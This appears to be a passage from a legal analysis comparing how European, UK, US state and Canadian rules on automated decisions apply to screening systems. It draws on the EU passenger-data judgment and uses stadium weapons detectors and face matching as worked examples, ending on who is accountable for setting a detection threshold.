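The most relevant European judgment on screening, *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19), concerns air travel. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit, which compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged the arrangement. The Court of Justice upheld the directive in June 2022, but only by interpreting it narrowly.

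The directive requires staff to review every match individually before passing it to the authorities. Figures before the court suggest why this is needed, since staff found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated comparison in 2018 and 2019 had been wrongly matched. At that rate, if the system flagged 600 passengers, staff would pass at most 100 to the authorities.

That is good evidence that reviewers changed outcomes. It doesn't show that they were always right, because if a reviewer mistakenly dismissed a real suspect, that would also count as a wrong match. The review also couldn't catch anyone the system had missed.

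The judges required member states to give reviewers clear rules, so that a passenger's treatment doesn't depend on who handles the match. They also said that the authorities should give the human review priority over the automated result.

The court also required the units to fix their criteria in advance, make them specific and proportionate, and consider facts that point away from suspicion as well as towards it. The judges ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. A model that stops learning before deployment might escape that ban. But the judges also worried that people couldn't properly challenge a match if nobody could explain why the program had produced it, and that concern applies to such a model too.

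### The tests at a stadium gate

The table applies these tests to two cases at a private stadium where a guard responds to each alert. In the first, he searches a visitor after a weapons detector flags her, and in the second, he refuses her entry after a face match. Each law is assumed to apply where the stadium is.

| Law | What brings a system under it | Weapons detector, then a search | Face match, then refused entry |
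|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Probably outside: little personal data and a minor effect | Possibly covered, if refusal is significant and the guard doesn't really review the match |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing, which can include a score that others rely on heavily | Probably outside, for the same reasons | Possibly covered, perhaps even with a guard, if he relies heavily on the match |
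| California | Output used without human involvement in a listed kind of decision | Outside | Outside, though using face data may require a risk assessment |
| Colorado | Output that materially influences a listed kind of decision | Outside | Outside |
| Canada | A federal system that assists or replaces human judgment | Outside: not a federal department | Outside: not a federal department |
| EU AI Act | A listed high-risk use that isn't exempt | Probably outside: not a listed use | Covered from 2 December 2027, with two people confirming each match |
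| Passenger data judgment | Automated screening of airline booking data | Outside, but a useful comparison | Outside, but a useful comparison |

The weapons detector falls outside all of these tests, mostly for reasons unrelated to how well the guard does his job. Even if a camera picture of the visitor on the guard's tablet counts as personal data, a one-minute search is probably too minor for the British or European rules to apply. Other laws still apply, such as the rules on misleading advertising that the FTC used against Evolv.

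Face matching is different because it identifies people. Even so, being turned away from a football match may not count as "significant". The ICO's draft suggests considering factors such as access to essential services and the effect on someone's reputation. A wrongly banned fan could have a weak case on access to essential services, while someone barred from the only supermarket in a small town would have a much stronger one.

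Where the British test applies, a refusal falls outside the rules on automated decisions if the guard compares the photographs properly and is free to admit the visitor. Where the AI Act's test applies, a colleague would still need to confirm the match.

### The person who set the threshold

The British and Californian tests and Article 14 mainly concern the reviewer's powers. Colorado's threshold for coverage, Article 6(3) and the SCHUFA ruling concern how much the output influences the decision, while in Canada it is enough that the system assists. Most of these tests don't address the manager who chooses a detector's sensitivity setting, because they concern the reviewer or the output.

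The ICO's draft says that designing or building a system doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, because it happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. By the same reasoning, choosing a threshold months before a match wouldn't count either.

But the draft also treats some rules as human decisions. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, and its till rejects the others, the ICO regards the shop as having made the decision. The ICO's example of software that assesses would-be tenants suggests that it would treat a face-matching result as the system's decision, even if a person chose a simple rule such as "stop everyone who scores 0.8 or more". A till only has to recognise the type of card, whereas a face-matching system has to evaluate a face before it can apply the rule. The person who chose the threshold would then not be treated as involved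 in the decision or responsible for it.

In Colorado, a vendor must tell deployers about an update to the default settings if the update is likely to materially affect the system's results. In discrimination cases, courts must apportion fault between the vendor and the deployer, which is close to the view that authority is shared. The law also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's unlawful discrimination. If the law covered stadiums, those provisions would limit some of the clauses that sellers of screening equipment use.

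Under the AI Act, vendors of high-risk systems will have to tell deployers how accurate their products are. That would help a manager choose a threshold, but it wouldn't require her to justify it. The passenger data judgment goes furthest, because it requires the people who choose the criteria to be able to show that the criteria are specific, proportionate and non-discriminatory. However, it applies only to passenger data, and a threshold on a face match isn't quite the same as a list of suspicious booking patterns.

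For remote biometric identification, the AI Act will also require systems to log who verified each match, but not who chose the threshold.
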